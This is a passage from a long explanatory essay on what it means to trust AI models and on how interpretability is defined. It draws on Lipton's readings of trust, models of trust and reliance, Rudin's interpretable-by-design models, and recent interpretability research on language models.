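# Trust in AI models: confidence in accuracy, comfort with understanding, willingness to delegate, and how trust is measured

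## What it can mean to trust a model

Researchers in machine learning, psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) study trust in AI models. They examine when people believe a model's outputs or act on them, and whether people are right to do so. Much of the recent interest comes from a claim, often made in passing, that a machine learning model must be interpretable, meaning roughly that people can understand it, before anyone can trust it. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "trust" means, because people use the word for several attitudes, and someone can have one without the others.

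A radiologist is reading head scans when software marks a suspected bleed on one she had thought was normal. A colleague asks whether she trusts the software. She could say yes, because it finds most bleeds and she expects it to keep finding them. She could say no, because she doesn't know why it marked that spot and is uneasy working with something she can't understand. Or she could say that she would never let it sign off a scan she hadn't read herself. Each of these answers the question, and she could give all three without contradicting herself.

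AI tools for detecting intracranial hemorrhage are in routine use. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who had one available while they read scans remotely. About half (50.8%) agreed that they trusted its output when it matched their own reading, but only two (3.1%) agreed that they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

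Other radiologists raised all three concerns when asked more open-ended questions. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 of them in Amsterdam and Zurich. Seventeen named accuracy and reliability as factors in their trust, and 15 wanted to keep human oversight. Nine named transparency, meaning knowing who built the system and how, and having some idea of how it reaches its conclusions. Most of the 18 felt they didn't need the full technical details, and many compared the understanding they wanted to their working knowledge of a CT or MRI scanner. These are counts of who raised each theme in a small group who had all used AI before, so they are weak evidence about the profession at large.

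Evidence that a model is accurate may not be enough for radiologists to sign off on its results. In *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, an interview study, radiologists said that before trusting AI they would require scientific validation, assessment by an independent body, and their own testing on thousands of mammograms. Even then, they said they would put their own opinion first, and one said, "I wouldn't sign the AI results."

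### Models, test scores and explanations

The software in the example is a model, a program that has learned from data to turn an input into an output. Its developers gave a learning algorithm a large collection of scans, each labelled with the right diagnosis, and the algorithm produced a model that can estimate how likely a new scan is to show a bleed. Developers usually keep a random sample of the labelled scans out of training and test the model on them. The share it gets right is its held-out test accuracy.

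Anyone with the outputs and the right answers can compute this score without looking inside the model. In *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), a post on the data-science site KDnuggets, Zachary Lipton argued that interpretability must therefore mean something other than accuracy. People can measure the accuracy of any model that diagnoses diabetes, however opaque, but they call only some of these models interpretable.

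A model is a black box when people can see its outputs but cannot follow how it produces them. Neural networks, the usual choice for reading images, have this reputation. One response is to attach an explanation to each output, such as a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced it, a sentence in plain English, or a few similar past cases. Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are produced after the output and may not describe how the model reached it. Transparency is stricter because it requires understanding how the model itself works. People use "interpretability" to mean either post-hoc explanation or transparency.

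### Lipton's four readings, and three senses

A year after the post, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, challenged papers that recommended interpretability as a way to earn trust or as a precondition for it. In a short passage, Lipton asks what trust is and offers four possible meanings without choosing among them.

Lipton considers four things that trust in a model could mean. It could be "simply confidence that a model will perform well", in which case a sufficiently accurate model has already shown that it deserves trust, and interpretability adds nothing. Trust could also be subjective, since a person "might feel more at ease with a well-understood model" even when the understanding serves no obvious purpose. Where the training goal differs from what people want in practice, trust could mean confidence that the model will do well on "the real objectives and scenarios".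 Lipton gives the example of a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. A person might trust it to predict accurately but not to account for racial bias in its training data, or for the way its forecasts keep sending officers back to neighborhoods they already over-police. Finally, trust could mean feeling comfortable "relinquishing control" to a model. In this sense, it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many, because a person loses little by handing control to a model that fails only where people also fail.

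Confidence in a model's performance and confidence about its real objectives seem to be the same attitude, judged by different standards. In both, a person expects the model to do well, but "well" can mean either a low error rate on the test or everything that people care about once the model is in use. These standards can differ widely. The 2018 version of Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a hypothetical image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. It might learn to call every orange object a basketball and still score well on held-out pictures from the same collection. Someone who doubts the classifier after hearing this example has the same sort of attitude as someone who doubted it because of a poor test score, but has better evidence.

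So the four readings come down to three senses. Confidence is the expectation that the model will perform well on what matters. Comfort is feeling at ease with a model because one understands it, or believes one does. Willingness to delegate is readiness to let the model decide without checking its output. The first sense merges two kinds of confidence, but Lipton's remark about interpretability having no purpose fits only the narrower kind, and may well be wrong once "what matters" includes things that no test score records.

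The paper changed over time, and anyone who cites it for the idea of giving up control is citing a later layer. The version that Lipton first posted, in June 2016, had only the other three readings. The one about relinquishing control arrived with the revision of March 2017, and it stayed when the magazine *ACM Queue* printed the paper in its May–June 2018 issue and when *Communications of the ACM* did so that October. (The 2015 post did not divide trust up at all, though it did remark that medical practitioners hesitate to defer to a machine's judgment.)

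Smaller edits also changed how Lipton wrote about trust. The revised workshop paper says that a model that errs only where humans err "may be considered trustworthy". The magazine text changes this to "you might trust the model". In the *Queue* introduction, Lipton asks whether interpretability means a low-level understanding of a model's mechanism. In the *Communications* version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the question is instead whether trust requires that understanding.

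### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A model is trustworthy if it will do what people trust it to do, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Trust is a person's attitude toward the model, and reliance is acting on the model's output. Treating trust and trustworthiness as the same thing causes a good deal of confusion.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases where people relied on automation too much or too little. Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Under-reliance means rejecting a system when it is right, as operators in some paper mills did when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Appropriate reliance means following a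 system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

Trust influences whether people rely on a system, but doesn't determine it. Lee and See draw on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated system but not use it because there is too little time or switching it on is too much trouble. Several radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues commented that the software's output was sometimes late or missing when they were ready to report, which would prevent them from relying on it even if they trusted it. People might also rely on a system they don't trust. About a third of the radiologists (32.3%) agreed that they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software, which would be a reason to follow it without trusting it, though the survey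 did not record what they did.

Definitions of trust place it at different points in this chain. The definition researchers cite most comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management paper about people at work. It defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...", based on the expectation that the other will do something important to the trusting party, and "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so trust on this account is the willingness to take a risk, and actually taking it is a further step.

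Mayer and colleagues use the definition to distinguish trust from cooperation, predictability and confidence. People can cooperate with someone they distrust if a powerful manager will punish any betrayal, because then they run little risk. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but no one will want to bring that boss bad news. Mayer and colleagues use "confidence" in a different sense from the one above. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, they reserve it for cases where a person never considers the alternatives, as when someone leaves home each morning without a weapon.

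The 50.8% of surveyed radiologists who trust the software when it agrees with them may not be reporting much trust in Mayer's sense, because a radiologist who has already reached the same reading risks little by relying on the software. The 3.1% figure better reflects trust in that sense, because there the radiologist would have something to lose by accepting the software's reading over their own.

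Mayer and colleagues' definition assumes a trusted party that seems to act with a will of its own, so it fits software awkwardly. Lee and See wrote theirs to cover machines as well as people. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They chose an attitude rather than a willingness because workload and self-confidence also affect what people intend and do, and a definition based on intention would mix those effects with the effect of trust. *Trust Us*, a later paper on appropriate trust in AI, combines the two definitions by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. For example, a radiologist whose opinion of the software stays the same might let it measure a harmless cyst unchecked but refuse to let it rule out a bleed.

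### Trusting a model to do something in particular

All of these definitions leave open what the person trusts the model to do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) make this explicit as a contract, an idea they take from the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant. A contract here is any stated or implied expectation about the model's behavior in a particular context of use, such as giving correct answers, keeping data private or not discriminating by race.

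Under their definitions, a model is trustworthy to a contract if it can uphold that contract. A person trusts the model to uphold the contract if the person perceives it as trustworthy in that respect and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. A person distrusts the model if the person perceives it as untrustworthy in that respect and therefore does not accept the vulnerability. Distrust is thus a belief, so someone with no opinion about a model neither trusts nor distrusts it. Trust also requires the person to perceive some risk.

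In the radiology survey, 43.1% of the 65 respondents agreed that the software rarely missed clinically important bleeds, but only 18.5% found its false alarms infrequent enough to be acceptable. These are two separate contracts, and a single question about whether respondents trusted the software would have hidden the difference between them.

Jacovi and colleagues use "reliance" differently from Lee and See, who use it to describe behavior. They follow the philosopher Annette Baier, who says we merely rely on a stool to bear our weight and do not feel betrayed when it breaks. Jacovi and colleagues argue that "trust" is the better word for AI because people tend to attribute intentions to AI systems. Lee and See's meaning of "reliance" is more useful for studying what people do with a model's output.

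With trust and trustworthiness separated, four combinations are possible. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, sets them out in a table built on the definitions of Jacovi and colleagues:

| | The model can uphold the contract | The model cannot uphold the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The person trusts it | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust |
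| The person distrusts it | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust |

The table shows that more trust is not always better. An explanation that leads people to distrust a bad model helps them. Miller complains that most studies of explanations count any rise in trust as a success, usually without establishing whether the trust was warranted, and rely on what people say about their trust without checking what they do.

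Trust in the top left box is not always warranted. Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust as trust that results from the model's trustworthiness. Suppose a user trusts a good model because it has an attractive interface. That trust is unwarranted, because it would have been just as strong if the model had been poor. It may cause no harm while the model is good, but it can mislead the user when a bad model has an equally attractive interface. As a real example of the influence of presentation, Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2018 study of a clinical display that could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

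This is a stricter standard than Lee and See's calibration, which requires only that a person's level of trust match what the system can do. Jacovi and colleagues treat the two ideas as much the same, but the user with the handsome interface seems to be well calibrated by luck. Their definition can be tested by measuring how much people trust the model, making the model worse or better, and measuring their trust again. If their trust does not change, it was not based on the model's trustworthiness.

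Jacovi and colleagues name two sources of warranted trust in a model and compare both to reasons for trusting a doctor. Extrinsic trust comes from a record of behavior, like a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses. For a model, this record is its results on test sets or in actual use. It supports trust only as far as the evaluation is sound, so the test cases have to resemble those the user will face. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, as when a doctor backs up a claim with respected studies. The user has to understand how the model really reasons, and that reasoning has to match the user's own idea of how such a decision should be made. A small decision tree is easy to follow because it reaches its answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. But a layperson who has no idea how an expert would approach the task can follow every step and still gain no intrinsic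 trust.

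## Lipton's argument that interpretability is several ideas

Like "trust", "interpretability" is one word that people use for several things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* starts from a puzzle about the research literature, where papers often called their models interpretable without explaining what they meant. Either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined. After surveying the papers, Lipton concluded that it was ill-defined. The argument has four steps:

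1. Researchers want interpretability for different purposes, such as earning trust, finding causes or checking for discrimination.
2. They apply the word to different properties of models and explanations.
3. A model can have one of these properties and lack another.
4. So a claim that a model is interpretable has no fixed meaning until someone says which property they have in mind.

Lipton thinks "interpretability" covers "several distinct ideas", each of which may be clear on its own, so he is not calling the word meaningless. A hospital that orders an "interpretable" model might receive a list of three rules or a neural network that displays similar past cases, and either supplier could claim to have met the order. If the hospital names the property it wants, it can check whether the model has it. Lipton asks researchers to be specific in the same way. Those who claim some form of transparency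 can demonstrate it directly, and those who offer post-hoc explanations should state what the explanations are for and show that they work.

Lipton began with a narrower argument in the 2015 post on KDnuggets, where he questioned whether large linear models are necessarily more interpretable than neural networks. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Articles often presented logistic regression, a common model of this type, as the interpretable alternative to a neural network.

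### What people want interpretability for

Lipton finds five purposes of interpretability in the literature, including trust and learning about causes. Models trained on labelled examples pick up associations, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, and researchers hope that studying a model will suggest causal hypotheses to test. An association alone doesn't show that one thing causes the other, because some unobserved factor might produce both.

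People also want to know whether a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, apparently because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used this model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients might no longer get the treatment that had lowered their risk.

A fourth purpose is to inform a human decision-maker. Lipton compares this to a PhD student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser just names a conference, the student can't combine the adviser's knowledge with their own.

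The last purpose is fairness. Courts use models to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and accuracy scores give little assurance that the predictions don't discriminate by race. People affected by such decisions may also want to contest them. Lipton argues that this would require explanations whose claims can be proved false, and a way to change the decision if they are. Little interpretability research at the time dealt with this.

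An explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another. Similar past cases could help a doctor reach a diagnosis, but an auditor couldn't use them to determine whether the model relied on race. Purposes can also conflict. The credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression partly because it considers the method interpretable, but applicants who know what goes into a score can manipulate their scores, for example by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This could make the score a worse predictor of who will repay.

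Lipton argues that all five purposes involve something a model's test score leaves out, since otherwise people would be satisfied with the score. On this view, the demand for interpretability is a sign that training optimizes something different from what people want from the model in use. For example, an employer may want a hiring model to choose productive staff ethically and legally, but nobody knows how to write ethics as a function for a computer to maximize.

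This inference seems a little hasty. People might ask for an explanation out of habit or because it puts them at ease, and Lipton recognizes that some demands for transparency may come from institutional bias against new methods. The thesis is more plausible as an account of demands made for good reasons.

Even when there is a real mismatch, an interpretation may not fix it. For some problems, Lipton suggests developing training objectives and performance measures that capture more of what people want instead. For others, no interpretation could help. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) imagines people who insist that anything that decides on loans must know what a loan is. A model that has only learned to match inputs to labels doesn't have that knowledge, so no explanation could reveal it.

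### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton distinguishes three versions of transparency, which concern the whole model, its parts and its training.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Given an input, they could work through every calculation and reach the output in a reasonable time. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that a learning algorithm called CORELS produced from Florida court data. The model predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

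- they are male and aged 18 to 20;
- they are aged 21 to 23 and have two or three prior offenses;
- they have more than three prior offenses.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Anyone can apply this model in a few seconds.

Simulatability can refer to the size of the model or to the work needed to produce one output. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions in a row can have more than a million endpoints, which is far too many to read, but following it for a single patient takes only 20 steps. People will disagree about how much time is reasonable, but Lipton points out that limited human capacities restrict the range of disagreement.

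A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one branch of a decision tree might contain all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model might represent how strongly an input is associated with the outcome. Even a model with simple arithmetic is not decomposable if its inputs are anonymous codes or complicated combinations of other measurements.

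*Algorithmic transparency* is about the training procedure. For a linear model, researchers can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. This offers some reassurance to anyone planning to retrain the model automatically as data come in. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, which have many layers of calculations. Their training methods are powerful, but researchers could not say in advance that these methods would work on a new problem.

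### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

Lipton thinks post-hoc explanation is the only kind of interpretability that humans have, since people may reach decisions by one process and explain them by another. A practical advantage of post-hoc explanations is that developers can add them to an opaque model without making it less accurate. Lipton describes four kinds of post-hoc explanation.

*Text explanations* put the reasons for an output into words. In one system Lipton describes, a model learned to play a game while a second model learned to describe its strategy. The second model trained on human players' explanations, so its descriptions could sound plausible without being accurate.

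*Visualizations* show in pictures what a model has learned. Engineers at Google, for instance, altered images to increase the activity of chosen units inside an image classifier. Dog faces appeared all over some images, probably because the classifier had trained on so many pictures of animals.

*Local explanations* describe what the model depends on near one input. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. Another method fits a small linear model that imitates the original model for similar inputs. Both kinds of explanation may hold only for inputs very close to the one explained, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map.

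*Explanations by example* point to cases that the model treats as similar. A program might support its diagnosis of a malignant tumor by displaying other tumors that the model groups with it. Doctors likewise cite case studies to support a treatment.

Lipton adds that the line between transparency and post-hoc explanation isn't absolute, because researchers use some post-hoc methods to try to work out what individual parameters do. Researchers also had no agreed standard for judging whether a post-hoc explanation was correct, and sometimes asked people which explanation they preferred.

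### How the properties come apart

Applying these properties to four decision-makers shows how little they have to do with one another:

| | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent | Open to post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with a few familiar inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear model with thousands of engineered inputs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deep neural network that reads raw images | No | Inputs only | No | Yes |
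| Human expert | No | No | No | Yes |

Whether a linear model is more interpretable than a neural network therefore depends on which property we compare. Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs and a small neural network has 20 weights. Someone with a calculator could work through the network in a few minutes but would need days for the linear model. But the linear model's training procedure is better understood.

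The linear model may also be less decomposable. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, such as the pixels of a scan, so people at least know what the inputs are. A linear model often needs inputs hand-engineered by specialists to match their performance. In a 2016 study of medical records, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel found that linear models approached the accuracy of neural networks only by losing decomposability.

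A decomposable model can also mislead people about causes. Lipton's example is a linear model that predicts flu from vaccination and other inputs. The weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 older people and 200 of 1,000 younger people have had the vaccine. Among older people, 10% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among younger people, 2% of the vaccinated and 4% of the unvaccinated do. The vaccine halves the risk in both groups. But across all 2,000 people, 8.4% of the vaccinated catch flu, compared with 7.2% of the unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are older.

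A linear model that predicts flu from vaccination status alone would give vaccination a weight of plus 1.2 percentage points. If the model also includes age, the weight becomes minus 6. Both models are simple, and each weight correctly describes an association in the data. But someone who read the first model as an explanation of what causes flu would conclude that the vaccine is harmful.

In the 2017 paper, Lipton disagrees with some people who dismiss interpretability altogether because of the bottom row of the table. They argue that society already trusts human experts whose brains nobody can inspect, so it shouldn't ask more of models. Lipton responds that people can explain their actions by drawing on what they know about the world, and that those who deny this still ask others to explain themselves.

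Lipton also criticizes the proponents of interpretability in the same paper. Its title comes from a fictional researcher who insists that doctors will never accept a diagnosis from a neural network without an explanation. Lipton complains that researchers offer technical solutions before they have worked out the question, and that their only proof that a model is interpretable is sometimes an attractive picture. He adds that researchers blame neural networks for problems that linear models share, such as relying on spurious correlations.

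Lipton thinks both sides go wrong by not saying what they mean by "interpretable". A linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple. It might also be interpretable in the sense of giving verbal explanations, if someone adds a method for producing them, but it doesn't explain what its outputs depend on in the world. Nearly the opposite is true of a human decision-maker.

Lipton also observes that few researchers had asked doctors exactly what they wouldn't accept. When Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed radiologists years later, most wanted only the kind of working knowledge they had of a CT or MRI scanner. That is much less than any of Lipton's three kinds of transparency would provide.

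### Replies from philosophers

The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) think the confusion is easier to clear up than Lipton suggests. In *What is Interpretability?*, they argue that philosophers of science have had good accounts of explanation for decades, and that these accounts apply to neural networks as they do to anything else. They attribute the confusion to treating explanation, understanding and interpretation as the same thing.

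One account they use is the deductive-nomological model, which the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in the 1940s. On this account, explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract iron-based metals (the law) and someone has brought a magnet near it (the particular fact).

Erasmus and colleagues apply this to a neural network that grades the density of breast tissue on mammograms. To explain one of its outputs, they would list every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The output follows from these by deduction. Nobody could take in such a list, but they argue that it is still an explanation, because adding premises doesn't make a deduction less valid. Complexity only makes the explanation harder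 to understand, to a degree that varies from person to person.

They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. One way to do this is to explain fewer cases. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. For positive inputs alone, the explanation can be simpler, because the output equals the input. Another way is to use a simpler function whose outputs are close to the network's.

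In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez disputes the first half of this account. He argues that the claim that neural networks are always explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means a true description that people can give. Páez points out that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a list of weights describes one particular object. This seems to be a serious problem for the deductive-nomological version.

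Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights a network uses, because many different sets of weights would perform equally well. This is less convincing, because it shows only that the training data don't determine the weights. The developers still have a file that contains them.

Even if Erasmus and colleagues' definition is right, claims about interpretability still need qualification. A saliency map and a short list of rules could both make the same network easier to understand, but a buyer would still need to know which one was on offer, whom it helped and what it helped them do.

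Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, goes further than Lipton and questions whether there is an important black box problem at all. Krishnan agrees that terms like interpretability lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms, which makes it impossible to tell whether a technical property such as sparsity captures the concept. But Krishnan's main point is that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and people who treat it as the goal overlook other ways to achieve those ends. For example, an auditor who suspects a hiring model of discrimination could compare its outputs for equally qualified men and women without looking inside it.

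Knowing how a model works might not justify its decisions. In a summary of *Against Interpretability* (2021) for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pedeferri quotes Krishnan's comparison to a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. The description may be true, but it doesn't give a reason to accept the answer.

Krishnan's approach works best when people know what they are worried about and can test for it, and is less helpful for problems nobody has thought of. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. An auditor would test for this only after suspecting it, and one way to start suspecting it is to look at what the model uses. This seems a good reason to keep the concept of interpretability, and Krishnan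 doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning it.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similar approach to medicine but still considers opacity a problem to the extent that it could prevent a model from working in new settings or worsen the decisions clinicians make with models.

Researchers can also study interpretability without first settling its definition. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat it as a latent property, which can't be observed directly but can be studied through its causes and effects, much as psychologists study intelligence. The causes include design choices, such as the number of inputs, and the effects include how well people can predict the model's outputs. Their experiments vary the causes and measure each effect separately. If the effects don't change together, that supports Lipton's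 view that interpretability is several properties.

### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin agrees with Lipton that there can't be a single definition of interpretability, but doesn't think this is much of an obstacle. What counts as interpretable depends on the field, and specialists choose constraints that make a model useful to them, such as a limit on the number of rules or a requirement that the predicted risk never fall as some input rises. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) takes the same approach and counts a model as interpretable only if it meets every constraint set by industry experts.

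For models made of rules, Rudin turns the idea into a formula. The algorithm looks for the model that minimizes

*share of training examples it gets wrong + λ × number of rules*

where λ (lambda) is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm will add a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible models is enormous, but CORELS found the best three-rule model for the Florida data in under a minute.

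Rudin compares this model with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but the two are about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. Using more factors also creates more chances for mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

COMPAS is also a different kind of black box from a neural network. Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it, because experts designed it by hand. It is opaque because it's a trade secret, so better explanation methods wouldn't solve the problem.

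Rudin wants people to stop using post-hoc explanations of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation may also use different inputs from the model. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so an explanation could reproduce a model's predictions using race even if the model never used it.

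Rudin's position is more specific than the claim that models must be interpretable, and it mostly withstands Lipton's criticism. Rudin says which property matters (a form simple enough for the model's users to follow) and where it matters. Rudin also responds to the problem of people gaming credit scores, arguing that if applicants can raise their score without becoming more creditworthy, the score was badly designed, and that publishing it would pressure the company to improve it.

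### Whether transparency costs accuracy

Lipton and Rudin disagree most about what is lost by making models transparent. Lipton warns that developing transparent models to win doctors' trust could conflict with the longer-term goal of improving health care. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* advises people to make sure they have a good reason for wanting transparency when they give up predictive power for it.

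Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. When data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or number of prior offenses, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results made a bigger difference because it helped the team find and correct errors in the data. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is also harder to define, but argues that designers can make those models interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy.

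Recent results in medicine make Lipton's warning more pressing. In "Building Medical Superintelligence" (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported a study, published in *Science*, that compared its diagnostic system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests before diagnosing. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

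If a similar difference held for real patients, a hospital that rejected such a system for being opaque would give up a lot. But this doesn't show that transparency reduces accuracy, because physicians aren't transparent in any of Lipton's three senses. To show that, researchers would have to test a transparent model on the same cases. The separate scores also don't measure how well physicians would do with the system's help, which Grote thinks is one of the two things that should decide whether opacity matters.

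Rudin's own policy proposal might allow a system like MAI-DxO. It would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. MAI-DxO is built on large language models (neural networks that generate text), and there may be no equally good interpretable model to replace it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Position*, which Rudin co-wrote, that nobody knows how to build language models that are interpretable by design. Post-hoc methods are often the only way to study language models.

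### Whether the word is better defined for language models

Research on language models has given "interpretability" more meanings but no agreed definition. A January 2025 survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, reports that there is still no consensus on technical definitions of "interpretability" and "explainability", and then uses the two words interchangeably. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, divides the subject into behavioral, attributional, concept-based and mechanistic interpretability.

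Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers define their goals. They had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers on explainability or interpretability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% of the papers formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve, while 77% proposed a new method. They checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but such errors could not easily explain so large a difference.

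They also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. Of these, 58.8% said increasing trust was one of their goals, and 23.5% either had not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were. Moshkovitz and colleagues make much the same complaint as Lipton did almost a decade earlier, that researchers were producing solutions before defining the questions.

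Some researchers respond by spelling out the different meanings. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) discuss an "interpretability controversy" and reply to Lipton and Krishnan that people can interpret even complex neural networks. They sort interpretations by five attributes, such as whether they cover one input or the whole model, and whether they confirm an existing idea or reveal a new one. They disagree with Lipton less than they suggest, because Lipton never denied that people could interpret neural networks and asked researchers to make distinctions like these.

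Others want a single definition that people can test. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, argued that existing definitions give no guidance on how to design an interpretable model. Their next attempt, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), sets four conditions, each relative to a particular user:

- The user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
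- The model discards information that is irrelevant to the task.
- The model's concepts match the user's, so that "red" in the model means what the user calls red.
- The model has a form the user can reason about. If the user can only think in linear terms, the model must be linear.

The first condition is close to simulatability. Barbiero and colleagues consider it necessary but not sufficient, since a user might predict a model's outputs without understanding how it works. The condition is also impractical to check directly. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, and the user would have to predict the model's output correctly for all of them. The second condition makes checking easier by reducing the input to the few things that matter.

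These conditions are more precise than what Lipton found in the literature, but they don't show that researchers all meant the same thing by interpretability. Algorithmic transparency doesn't obviously correspond to any of the conditions, and common methods that score each input by its influence on the output fail the second. Researchers who call those methods interpretability would have to use the word more narrowly.

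Much of the interpretability research on language models is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations inside a network that produce its behavior. Of Lipton's ideas, it is closest to decomposability, except that researchers look for meaningful parts after training instead of designing them in. The explanations so far are partial. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says that they cover processes simpler than the high-level abilities people most want to understand. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) finds that when a method from Anthropic replaces a language model with a simpler one that people can read, the replacement leaves out part of how the original works.

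Here too, success in one sense of interpretability doesn't guarantee success in another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers may identify an internal mechanism, confirm by experiment that it affects a behavior, and still be unable to control that behavior reliably. They may also have found only one of several mechanisms that produce it. This might be enough for someone who wants to learn how a model stores facts, but not for someone who needs to prevent a dangerous output.

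*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) comes closest to Krishnan's advice to focus on the ends. It counts interpretability research as actionable if the findings lead people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, in pursuit of a further goal such as better performance, safety or better-calibrated trust. Researchers can use this test to judge whether their work is useful, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide whether a model it had bought was interpretable, because the test applies to research rather than to models.

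## Confidence that the model will be right

If trusting a model only means expecting it to perform well, there seems to be no need to look inside it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* puts this as a conditional. On that reading of trust, a sufficiently accurate model "should be demonstrably trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose". Lipton doesn't claim that trust is only this, and goes on to other readings. But the conditional deserves a closer look, because it offers a simple way to dismiss interpretability. Spelled out, it goes like this:

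1. To trust a model is to expect it to perform well.
2. A model performs well if it is accurate.
3. Anyone who has the outputs and the right answers can measure accuracy without looking inside the model.
4. So anyone can show that an accurate enough model deserves trust, and understanding how it works adds nothing.

Most problems with confidence in a model's answers come from equating good performance with accuracy. A figure such as "95% accurate" means little unless the reader knows which data it comes from, what counted as success, and whether it holds for the case at hand or only on average.

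### Accurate on which data

A good held-out test score shows only that a model works on new records like those it learned from. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk would have passed such a test, because the pattern it learned would also have appeared in the held-out records.

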